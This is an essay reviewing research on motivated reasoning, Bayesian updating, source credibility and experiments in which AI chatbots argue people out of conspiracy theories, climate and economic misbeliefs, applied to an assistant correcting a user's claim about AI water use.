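Bayes' rule shows how. It gives the confidence a perfectly consistent reasoner should have in a claim after seeing new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, where 90% confidence means odds of 9 to 1:

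odds after = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

Suppose the abstainer is 90% sure that an average chatbot reply uses a bottle of water. She then reads a much lower figure, published by an AI company. If she thinks she would be four times as likely to see such a figure if the bottle claim were false, she should divide her odds of 9 to 1 by four. That gives 2.25 to 1, or 69%. But if she thinks the company would publish a low figure almost regardless of the truth, she might consider the figure only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is false. Her odds would then fall only to 6 to 1, or 86%.

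An observer who expected 69% might call her stubborn. But she has followed the rule exactly, and her distrust of the company is reasonable.

The engineer reads the same figure. He starts at 10% and trusts the company, so he divides his odds by four and ends at about 3%. The two were 80 points apart before reading it and are 83 points apart afterwards, although both moved towards the evidence and neither reasoned badly. Even backfire, where evidence against a belief strengthens it, is possible without a motive. She might think that companies advertise low figures mainly when they have something to hide. If that made the figure 1.5 times as likely when the bottle claim is true as when it is false, her confidence should rise to 93%.

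Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this problem undermines the two most common experimental designs. In the first, researchers describe the same study as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, as in the death-penalty and handgun experiments. But reversing the conclusion also changes whether it fits what participants already believe. Someone with good grounds for thinking that gun bans reduce crime has reason to doubt a study that finds the opposite. In the second, researchers attribute the same policy to one party or the other. This changes how welcome the policy is, but it also gives participants information, because a voter who has usually agreed with her party can reasonably take its support as a sign that she would like the policy.

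Kahan replies, in a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, that motivated reasoning lies in the weight people give to evidence, which is the 4 or the 1.5 in the example. A motivated reasoner adjusts that weight to fit the conclusion her group prefers. Starting from a different belief does not count. The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because the abstainer ends at 86% whether her 1.5 reflects years of misleading corporate claims or she settled on it after seeing which conclusion the figure supported.

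Stagnaro and colleagues partly separated the effect of political identity from that of prior beliefs by recording what participants already believed about each topic and adjusting for it. The advantage for politically welcome answers fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, so prior beliefs do not seem to explain most of it. This is some of the better evidence that political identity itself affects how people read data, although a survey question measures prior beliefs only roughly.

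### Answers people do not mean

Some apparent bias comes from people who understand the evidence and give a different answer anyway. They may want to show support for their side or disbelief in the study, or they may guess in the direction they prefer. Researchers test for this by paying participants for correct answers. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked nationally representative samples about the state of the economy and found that both payment and on-screen appeals for accuracy shrank the differences between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Khanna and Sood report that such incentives have cut partisan bias by as much as half.

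Khanna and Sood applied the idea to Kahan's handgun table. They offered some participants ten cents for the correct answer, but only after the table had disappeared from the screen, so the money could not make anyone read it more carefully. In the first two of their three studies, unpaid opponents of concealed handguns were 14.4 points more accurate when the result suited them, and unpaid supporters were 12.0 points more accurate. With payment, the opponents' bias vanished, but the supporters' bias remained, at 13.9 points. The opponents therefore seem to have misreported what they had read, while the supporters misread the table.

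A second task, about the minimum wage, also gave mixed results. Opponents of an increase showed a bias of 27.3 points, which payment reduced to 16.3. Supporters were more accurate when the result went against them, which is not what we would expect if people were misreading the result or answering insincerely.

Payment also made participants' ratings of the handgun study more biased. They rated how convincing and well done it was on a scale from 0 to 10. Without payment, they rated the study 0.08 points higher when its result was welcome than when it was unwelcome. With payment, the difference was 0.42 points. Some people who admitted what the numbers showed seem to have compensated by trusting the study less, a pattern Khanna and Sood compare to whack-a-mole. An assistant might see something similar when a user accepts a figure but then questions who funded the study.

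Nyhan thinks insincere survey answers explain little about the most important disputes. Paying people for correct answers might make them think harder or guess differently, rather than reveal what they already believed. On prominent issues, payment reduces false answers only modestly. Partisans also make costly financial decisions that match their stated beliefs, which suggests that they are sincere. So a user who tells an assistant that AI is draining the rivers probably believes it.

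### What remains of the theory

Motivated reasoning is real, but it plays a much smaller role than researchers once thought. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that rule out differences in prior beliefs or trust as explanations. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes one such experiment, published by Michael Thaler in 2024. Participants first guessed a figure, choosing a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then saw a message that the true figure was higher, or that it was lower, and judged whether to trust it. Given their guesses, both messages were equally plausible, but participants still tended to trust a message more when it moved them towards what they wanted to believe.

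Little and Nunnari ran a similar test with real political information. It relied on the principle that the order in which a rational person learns two facts should not affect what she concludes. In their first study, participants read about proposals from recent American referendums and learned which party's politicians had endorsed them. An endorsement from a participant's own party had more than twice the effect of an argument in favour. But the endorsement had no more effect when participants saw it before the arguments, and it could have influenced how they read them, than when they saw it afterwards. Participants also did not remember arguments better when these matched an endorsement they had already seen. They followed their party, but there was no sign that loyalty distorted how they read the arguments.

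The second study left out the parties and assigned each participant to argue for or against a proposal. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those arguing against. When they knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning depends more on whether people are arguing than on who they are. If they are right, an assistant has a reason to avoid turning a question about water use into a debate, since a user who has to defend a side may start reading for points that support it.

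Tappin and McKay's *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026) found across two large experiments that information about a policy weakened the influence of party endorsements, while getting people to think harder did not. This suggests that an assistant would do better to tell a user what a figure includes than to urge her to reflect.

Not everyone accepts that the question is close to settled. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola argues that a convincing test has to change people's motives and nothing else, and that earlier experiments had not done this cleanly. The order test detects only motives that the experiment triggers partway through, whereas the abstainer and the engineer already have theirs when the conversation starts. It also used a referendum proposal, which few people build their identity around.

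In *The Fairest Test*, a researcher who worked with Porter and Wood on Covid-19 misinformation describes having the same doubt about his own results. Beliefs kept moving towards the evidence, even among sceptics, but perhaps people didn't care enough about those beliefs to defend them. He thought a fair test would have to ask each participant what they cared about and then confront them with an argument written for them. Tailoring the arguments this way was impractical before GPT-3.

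## What happens when an AI presents the counter-evidence?

When an AI uses specific facts to answer someone's own reasons for a false belief, they usually become less sure of it, although most people go on believing it. The strongest results come from experiments on conspiracy theories, in which a single conversation lowered belief by about 20% and the effect had not detectably faded two months later. Similar conversations about climate change have had weaker effects, which mostly wore off within a month.

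### Talking to conspiracy believers

Psychologists have often treated conspiracy believers as the clearest example of people who ignore evidence. On this view, a conspiracy theory satisfies a need, such as for certainty or control, so facts do little to change the belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), suspected instead that believers had rarely heard good enough counter-evidence. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people can believe the same one for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal easily misses whatever convinced them. A language model can respond to each person's particular points.

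The researchers tested this in two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory of some kind. Both followed the same steps:

1. Participants described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to believe it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each answer into a one-sentence statement.
3. Participants rated the statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who rated it 50 or higher.
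4. Participants in the treatment group then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The model had their statement, their rating and their reasons, and instructions to persuade them out of the belief. A randomly chosen control group talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs.
5. Everyone rated the statement again.

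Participants knew that they were talking to an AI.

In the first experiment, average belief fell by 21.4% among people who discussed their theory and by 1.0% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the 100-point scale. In the second, it fell by 19.4% and 2.9% respectively, a difference of 12.3 points. The conversations also reduced belief in politically charged theories, such as those about fraud in the 2020 presidential election, where belief fell by 10.6 points.

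About 27% of the treatment group in the first experiment ended below 50, meaning they now thought their theory more likely false than true. The rest still leaned towards it or were undecided.

The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no detectable fading of the effect either time. About 14% did not reply. Even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Belief in a list of other conspiracy theories, which the AI had mostly not discussed, also fell by about 3 points, and most of that drop lasted two months.

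A professional fact-checker rated 128 claims from a sample of the AI's conversations and found 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments, and the AI did not make them doubt it. That group is too small to show that an AI could not argue people out of a true belief.

The participants were paid survey-takers, and Costello and colleagues acknowledge that people who are active in conspiracy groups might be harder to move.

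### Removing one ingredient at a time

The 2024 experiments could not show why the conversations worked. People might have deferred to a machine they thought was neutral, warmed to a polite and patient listener, or given in to the volume of text. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in two more studies with 2,193 Americans. The first study compared the original conversation with seven variants, each changing one thing. The confidence interval in the table gives the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well.

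| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original: AI told to persuade, using evidence | 10.9 | 8.7–13.1 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 | 7.9–15.3 |
| AI told to keep its replies short (about half the length) | 13.8 | 9.6–18.1 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 5.7–12.5 |
| Participants told that they would be debating the AI | 11.9 | 8.0–15.7 |
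| Belief rated before participants gave their evidence | 10.3 | 6.8–13.8 |
| Participants' own evidence left out of the statement they rated | 13.3 | 9.7–16.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 | 1.4–6.3 |

Only the version without facts differed clearly from the original. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking believers in a 9/11 conspiracy to think of the victims and first responders. Even the 3.8-point fall in belief may overstate this version's effect, because the first study had no control group. In the second study, people who talked about something unrelated still became 1.4 points less sure of their theory.

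The "no facts" instructions ruled out evidence, counter-arguments, alternative explanations and reasoning of any kind, so the study doesn't show which of these matters most. It does suggest that friendliness matters little. The AI told to inform made much less effort to build rapport than the original, but people's beliefs fell by about as much. Across the conversations, beliefs fell more in those where the AI gave more evidence and cited more sources, but not in those with more rapport.

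The most useful result for an assistant may be that informing people worked about as well as persuading them. But the informing version still gave a verdict, because its instructions were to explain why particular claims were true or false and what that meant for the theory as a whole.

The debate result is a little surprising, since Little and Nunnari found that people read information with more bias when they already know which side they have to argue. But participants were probably defending their theories in the original version too, in which case calling the conversation a debate would have changed little.

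The second study had 903 participants, used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and included a control group. Compared with the control conversation, the full conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more, and a single message responding to the participant's stated reasons lowered it by 10.3 points more. Costello and colleagues estimate that the message kept 79% of the full effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. The single-message result matters because many people ask an assistant only one question. But the AI in the study knew what the participant believed and why, which an assistant usually won't know after one question.

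These studies could reliably detect only large differences between versions. With around 130 people in most groups, the first study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the original effect. Disclosing the AI's aim might have made no difference or might have reduced the effect by as much as 6 points. The second study had the same chance of detecting a gap of 4.6 points between the single message and the full conversation. The results show that none of the versions with evidence is likely to have lost more than half of the effect, but they don't rule out smaller differences due to disclosure, length or dialogue.

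### When the belief matters to the person

Counter-evidence from an AI seems to reduce belief in a conspiracy theory even among people who care a lot about it, though by less. In the 2024 experiments, the effect was smaller among people who said the theory was more important to their view of the world. It was 5.8 points among those who gave the highest possible importance rating, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4.

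The 2026 results follow the same pattern. In the first study, belief fell by about 11.5 points among everyone who received a version with evidence, but by only 8.0 points among the 320 of them who had rated their theory as at least very important. In the second study, the effect was 9.8 points for people who met the same threshold and 14.7 points for those below it, although that difference could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues did not plan these comparisons in advance, so the exact numbers call for caution.

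The second study also asked participants how many of their friends and family had said they agreed with the theory, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (all). Among the quarter reporting the most agreement, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the control conversation did, little more than half the overall effect of 13.1 points. Costello and colleagues found no statistically clear trend across the scale and took this as evidence that social support does not protect a belief from correction. That conclusion is somewhat overstated. The best estimate is that beliefs shared by everyone close to a person fall about 6.5 points less than beliefs shared by nobody, though the uncertainty is wide enough to include no difference or one nearly three times as large.

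A harder test involved beliefs deeply tied to religion, ethnicity and prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory. A conversation with Claude lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with a control group, about as much as in the earlier experiments. The effect was weaker among the people who believed these theories most strongly overall.

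Rabb and colleagues also told a third group that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, but gave no arguments against it. The group's belief fell by only about 4 points. This makes it less likely that participants in these experiments were just saying what the researchers wanted to hear, since being told that their belief was dangerous should have prompted that too.

The study's data also show why tailoring counter-evidence to each person might help. When participants defended the theory that elites are deliberately replacing white Christians, 60% of their claims were made by only one person each, so a single leaflet could not answer them all.

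### Results on climate change

In the earliest large study of an AI talking to climate sceptics, 3,290 people chatted with GPT-3 about either climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. Chen, Shao and colleagues ran the study between December 2021 and February 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and published it in 2024 as *Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3’s communication with diverse social groups*. They compared the quarter of participants who were least convinced about climate change with everyone else.

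On five-point scales, the quarter of participants most sceptical about climate change were 0.42 points less satisfied with the conversation than the others and 0.69 points less willing to recommend the chatbot. Yet their attitudes moved 0.2 points further towards accepting climate change than other people's did, which is 5% of the scale's range (Chen and colleagues put it at nearly 6%). The pattern was similar for Black Lives Matter, where the least supportive quarter were 0.54 points less satisfied and moved 0.12 points further towards support.

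If this is right, developers cannot judge whether a conversation informed people by asking whether they enjoyed it. But the study is weak evidence of persuasion. It had no control group, because everyone talked to the chatbot about the subject on which the researchers then measured their attitudes. People selected for unusually low scores also tend to score closer to average the second time, whatever happens in between. This effect, called regression to the mean, could explain some or all of the extra 0.2 points. The reason for the dissatisfaction is also unclear. GPT-3 used fewer positive words with the sceptics, and participants complained of repetitive answers, so they may have disliked the quality of the replies more than the disagreement.

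Later experiments added control groups. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues asked people for their main reservation about climate change, and 1,947 gave one. Some then discussed it with an AI, while others discussed something unrelated or read a standard message about the scientific consensus. Discussing the reservation with an AI made people less sure of it, while the consensus message had no significant effect on how sure they were. Both made attitudes more favourable to climate action, but the AI discussion had a larger effect. It also influenced Republicans, though less than Democrats and independents. After a month, between 35% and 40% of the effect remained.

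A University of Queensland team led by Matthew Hornsey got weaker results with climate change sceptics. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* describes the changes in their views as small, inconsistent and likely to fade. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the changes had disappeared after two weeks. *Evaluating generative AI's potential to dispel misinformation about wind farms* (Pearson, Hornsey and colleagues, 2026) describes two later experiments with 2,405 wind farm opponents. Talking to ChatGPT reduced their agreement with false claims, but some of the effects faded, and the conversations did not always work better than static information.

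Remshard and colleagues studied 1,201 Americans who were already worried about climate change, which makes them much more like the abstainer. Such people tend to overestimate how much small actions reduce emissions and underestimate how much large ones do. Someone makes this mistake if she avoids chatbots to shrink her carbon footprint but never thinks about her car or heating.

One group talked to a specialised chatbot, which had data on how much different actions reduce emissions and tailored its advice to the person's circumstances. Others used an ordinary chatbot, searched the web or did nothing. Everyone then ranked 14 actions by their effect on emissions. The researchers scored how far each ranking was from the correct one, so lower is better. The specialised chatbot's users scored 4.01 on average, web searchers 4.18, ordinary chatbot users 4.23 and people who did nothing 4.26.

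Participants who used the specialised chatbot did better than those who used the ordinary one or did nothing, but their lead over those who searched the web fell just short of statistical significance. Web searchers did barely better than those who did nothing. All the differences were small, and they disappeared when participants simply rated each action's effect as small, moderate or large.

The specialised chatbot had a clearer advantage over web search on users' intentions. Its users were more willing to take actions that would make a large difference, but their better rankings did not explain this. Unlike in the conspiracy experiments, the AI seems to have done something other than supply facts. It may have made the actions seem more practical.

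*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) also found that people in Britain who researched political topics with a chatbot learned about as much as those who searched the internet. When people already want to look something up, the format may matter less than whether the information is accurate and relevant.

### How long the effect lasts

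The two-month result from 2024 looks unusual compared with later results, even those for conspiracy theories. Rabb and colleagues contacted their participants again after about five weeks and compared each person's change in belief at that point with their change immediately after the experiment. They estimated that 49% of the effect remained.

About 80% of the fall in belief lasted among people who had talked to the AI about their theory, so the 49% does not mean that they went halfway back to their old beliefs. Their average belief was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 straight afterwards and 70.3 at the follow-up. But belief in the control group also drifted down in the meantime, without any counter-evidence, which narrowed the gap between the groups.

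Ordinary written corrections fade too. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reviews fact-checks from Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom that still improved accuracy two weeks later, and others about Covid-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada whose effects disappeared within weeks. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, belief in corrected headlines rose again but stayed below belief in uncorrected ones.

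AI corrections may not be especially durable, although their initial effect is often larger. Even half of Rabb and colleagues' effect is about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with the average of 0.16 that Costello and colleagues cite for earlier methods of countering conspiracy theories, though many of those methods addressed people who did not already believe the theory. Little of the effect may last over longer periods. In experiments on attitudes rather than factual beliefs, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that an initial effect of 12.9 percentage points had shrunk to 1.9 points after a median of ten months.

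Correcting one false claim also doesn't seem to teach people to spot others. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations lowered belief in the misinformation they covered but didn't lastingly improve people's ability to judge other claims. An assistant that corrects the bottle-of-water figure should therefore expect to correct the next bad figure too.

### Why climate might be harder

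One likely reason is that many doubts about climate change are not factual errors. The most common reservation in the study by Czarnek and colleagues, at 15%, was that climate change has natural causes, which an AI can answer with evidence. But 10% of people felt overwhelmed by the problem, and 8% worried about the economic cost of climate policies. Someone who feels overwhelmed has not made a mistake for an assistant to correct. A conspiracy theory, by contrast, is usually a claim about what happened, and its supporters offer particular pieces of evidence that an AI can rebut.

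Party loyalty probably plays some part as well. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which conversations with ChatGPT made participants less certain of every false or unsupported belief associated with Democrats and most of those associated with Republicans. The exceptions were beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of Covid-19 vaccines. But loyalty can't be the whole explanation, because theories about the 2020 election are at least as partisan, and the 2024 conversations weakened belief in those.

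People also keep hearing about climate change from politicians, the news and their friends, whereas someone who doubts the moon landing may go months without hearing about it. Nyhan attributes the fading of other corrections to repetition, which could explain the faster fading here but not a smaller effect on the day itself.

Some of the gap comes from the studies' designs. The conspiracy experiments compared the AI with a chat about something irrelevant, such as pets. Hornsey's team compared it with a press release about a climate science report, which is a harder test because the press release can change minds too. About half of the effect remained after five weeks in Rabb and colleagues' study, and more than a third remained after a month in Czarnek and colleagues'. The difference in durability between conspiracy theories and climate change may therefore be smaller than the 2024 result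 suggests.

The claim that each prompt uses a bottle of water is more like the conspiracy theories in one respect, because it is specific and an assistant can show where the number came from and what is wrong with it. The abstainer's broader view that AI is bad for the environment is more like a climate attitude, since it mixes facts with values and she will keep hearing it from other people. The evidence therefore suggests that an assistant is more likely to change her mind about the water claim than about the broader view. But none of these experiments asked an AI to correct a claim about AI itself, where she has good reason to wonder whether the assistant is biased.

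## How much does it matter whether the user trusts the source?

Distrust usually weakens a correction without cancelling it. In the most direct test with an AI, people who read that ChatGPT was biased against their party changed their minds 28% less than people who read no warning. The source often matters little when people have no reason to suspect it. But they do have a reason when an assistant answers questions about AI's energy use, because the assistant's maker profits from a reassuring answer. Experiments with human advisers and drug trials suggest that admitting a conflict of interest also has drawbacks.

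### Knowing the truth and telling it

Source credibility is how competent and trustworthy an audience believes a source to be. Hovland and Weiss (1951) describe the classic experiment, which they ran with Yale students, in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. The students first rated how far they trusted a long list of people and publications. Five days later, they read articles on four current controversies, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Some saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students trusted, while others saw the same text attributed to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% trusted.

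Students moved towards an article's conclusion in 23.0% of cases when the source was trusted and 6.6% when it was distrusted, after subtracting the cases in which they moved away from the conclusion. Yet they learned the facts about equally well, answering 84.0% of quiz questions correctly after reading trusted sources and 81.5% after reading distrusted ones such as Pravda.

Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, with net changes of about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Their comparison included only 61 students. Early follow-up studies also found that the trusted source lost its advantage over time, but they did not find a reliable rise in the distrusted source's influence. An assistant therefore shouldn't count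 on a user accepting a correction later if they reject it today.

The source's effect also varied a great deal by topic. Oppenheimer moved opinion far more than Pravda did, but on the future of cinemas, a film gossip columnist whom only 21% of students trusted moved it slightly more than Fortune magazine did. With about 30 readers for each source, that difference could easily be chance, or the students may have thought the columnist knew about films.

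In a 1953 book, Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley divided credibility into expertise (whether the source knows the truth) and trustworthiness (whether the source would tell it). Google, for example, can measure its own data centres, so it knows better than any outsider how much energy a prompt to Gemini uses. The abstainer may accept that and still doubt that Google would publish an embarrassing figure. If so, telling her more about how carefully Google measures won't help much. She needs evidence that she can check without trusting Google, or a source that doesn't share Google's interest.

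### Speaking against one's own side

People tend to believe a source that says something against its own interest. Berinsky (2015) tested this in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, using the false rumour that officials on "death panels" would decide who deserved care under President Obama's health care law. In a July 2010 poll, 33% of Americans thought the rumour was true and another 22% were unsure.

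Berinsky, a political scientist, randomly assigned people to read different versions of a news story about the law. The versions differed in whether they corrected the rumour and whether the correction came from a Republican, a Democrat or a non-partisan source. A Republican's denial made both Republicans and Democrats more likely to reject the rumour. A Republican had a political reason to let the rumour spread. Readers would expect a Democrat to deny it whether or not it was true, so a Democrat's denial gave them little evidence.

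According to EGAP's *How to Handle Rumors*, a summary by a network of political scientists, the non-partisan correction did not work, and the Democratic one lowered support for the law. Even the Republican correction worked only in the short run. Berinsky (2017) still advised journalists and public leaders to look for the right person to deliver a correction, since who delivers it can matter as much as its content.

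The failure of the non-partisan correction is surprising, given how often plain factual corrections worked in Wood and Porter's experiments. This may be partly because Berinsky counted only firm rejection of the rumour as success, so someone who went from believing it to being unsure did not count. The experiment also covered a single rumour at the height of a political fight.

### Warning people that the AI is biased

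*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested what happens when people hear that an AI favours the other side. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such belief with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over three rounds of messages. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade participants of the economists' view without making anything up.

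Before the conversation, participants saw one of four randomly chosen screens. A control group saw no message. A second group read a general caution that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, and that people should treat them as helpful tools rather than the final word. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's media and might bias it against their own side's views.

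The fourth group read a similar warning plus facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both also saw a real photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

The table shows how far agreement with the mistaken belief fell, measured on a scale from 0 to 4. The figure for the general caution comes from the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, in which DiGiuseppe and Robison compare the caution with the control group.

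| What participants read first | Average fall in agreement | Reduction compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 1.20 | |
| General caution about AI bias | 1.17 | 2% (could be chance) |
| Warning that ChatGPT favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| Similar warning, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The confidence interval for the 28% reduction runs from 16% to 40%. Among people who had strongly agreed with the mistaken belief, 34.4% of the control group completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest warning.

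The true loss may be somewhat larger than 28%. Every participant talked to the AI, so we can't tell from the study how much agreement would have fallen without a conversation. It would probably have fallen a little through regression to the mean, because DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who agreed with a mistaken belief. If regression accounted for 0.2 points of the control group's fall, the conversation accounted for only 1.0 point, and the strongest warning removed about a third of that.

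The researchers thought a warning might make people put in less effort or dismiss the AI. They had another AI model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. They showed little sign of being more dismissive, although the measure of dismissiveness was less reliable.

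DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning. It also fits a more innocent explanation, which is that someone who has just heard that an adviser is biased has good reason to question the advice closely. In either case, the user is still telling the assistant what she finds unconvincing, and it can answer her.

The warnings also affected what people thought of AI. People who read the strongest warning rated the conversation 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Their general trust in chatbots fell by 0.10 standard deviations. In the long run, the reduced willingness could matter more than the 28%, because an assistant can't correct people who have stopped asking it questions.

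### Fact-checkers with visible politics

People seem much less bothered by an AI's politics when nobody warns them about it. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots from the same model, GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles, while the other did the same for the right. Both also had to cite fact-checking organisations such as Snopes where possible. Coloured badges showed each cited source's political leaning, and most participants judged the chatbots' politics correctly.

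In two experiments, 705 Americans rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then asked a chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again. In the first experiment, everyone used a left-leaning chatbot for four headlines and a right-leaning one for the other four. In the second, they chose one of the two chatbots and used it throughout. Among liberals, 89% chose the left-leaning chatbot, but only 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

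When a chatbot correctly called a headline true, participants' trust in the headline rose by 0.93 points in the first experiment and 1.09 in the second. When it correctly called one false, trust fell by 0.78 and 0.85. How far the chatbot's politics were from the participant's had no detectable effect on the fall. It affected the rise only when a true headline favoured the other side, where trust rose less if the chatbot also seemed to belong to that side than if it seemed moderate.

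That exception resembles Berinsky's result. If a right-leaning chatbot rates a headline that helps Republicans as true, the verdict matches the chatbot's slant, so a liberal has more reason to doubt it than the same verdict from a moderate chatbot.

The chatbots' wrong verdicts also changed people's minds. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about a point, roughly as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. When a chatbot called a false headline true, trust in it rose by 0.45 points in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. These figures are less certain because the chatbots got most headlines right. Even so, they suggest that making users trust an assistant more could also make them believe more of its mistakes.

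A warning about bias produced the 28% reduction, yet the openly partisan chatbots lost little influence. One explanation is that He and colleagues never told participants that the chatbots were biased. They listed some of the outlets each one used, such as The Guardian or Fox News, and participants drew their own conclusions. DiGiuseppe and Robison explicitly told participants that the AI might be prejudiced against people like them.

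DiGiuseppe and Robison compared an AI that came with a warning to the same AI without one, whereas He et al. compared two partisan chatbots with each other. Because He et al. had no neutral chatbot, their study could not show whether people trust any openly partisan chatbot a little less than a neutral one.

Finally, participants in the first study had more to defend, because they argued about economic beliefs they already held. Those in the second rated a random selection of recent headlines, many of which they had probably never seen. The two studies agree on the main point, since people who read the strongest warning still changed their views nearly three-quarters as much as those who read no warning.

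### An AI or a human expert

Some researchers suspected that AI corrections worked because people saw a machine as neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) by having GPT-4o argue against 955 people's conspiracy theories or other poorly supported beliefs. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and belief in the other claims fell by about 5. Neither drop differed detectably between participants who thought they were talking to an AI and those who were told it was an expert.

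In their comments afterwards, 45% of the "expert" group described talking to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding the people who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Describing the same source as an AI or an expert doesn't test the effect of distrust, since most people have no strong reason to distrust either. In an interview with Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Boissin said that the result did not mean sources never matter, and that her team planned to test an AI described as hostile or untrustworthy.

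A newer study found that the label did matter, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers had expected. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a Covid-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot, and some of them were told that it was a human, such as a journalist. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among those who thought they were talking to a person.

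Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and those who saw their partner as more neutral changed their minds more. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI, or that they pay more attention to the source when the subject affects their own health. But the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human. Sceptical people may also be harder to persuade, so excluding them could have made the human label look more effective than it was, although they had started with similar levels of belief.

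An assistant can't assume that people will see it as a neutral machine, especially when the question is about AI.

### When the assistant's maker has a stake

When a chatbot tells the abstainer that chatbots use little energy, the claim serves the interests of the company that made it. She has to consider that the company may have trained the chatbot to say so, or that its figures may come from companies with the same interest. Should the assistant raise this conflict of interest itself?

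Research on human advisers shows that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the people they advise with less accurate judgments. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar. Advisers who had seen the jar more closely gave them suggestions, and some of the advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more. The people they advised allowed for the bias, but not by enough, so their guesses were worse than those of people who weren't told about the incentive. The advisers may have felt entitled to exaggerate after giving a warning, or they may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

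Disclosing a conflict of interest need not lead an assistant to exaggerate, and its developer can check whether it does. But users would still have the same problem as the people receiving the advice, who knew that the adviser had a reason to mislead them but didn't know how much to adjust for it.

People can also discount a claim too much because of its source. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked American doctors to read summaries of invented drug trials. When doctors read that a drug company had funded a trial, they had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug, whether the trial's methods were strong or weak. If users reacted similarly to an assistant's disclosure, they would doubt a well-supported figure as readily as a poorly supported one.

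The experiment on bias warnings gives a rough estimate of how much such warnings reduce an AI's effect on people's beliefs. The general caution reduced belief change by only 2%, though the uncertainty range runs from an increase of about 12% to a reduction of about 17%. A mild statement that the AI might be biased is therefore unlikely to reduce belief change much. The partisan warning reduced it by 23%, and adding the facts about Altman raised the reduction to 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

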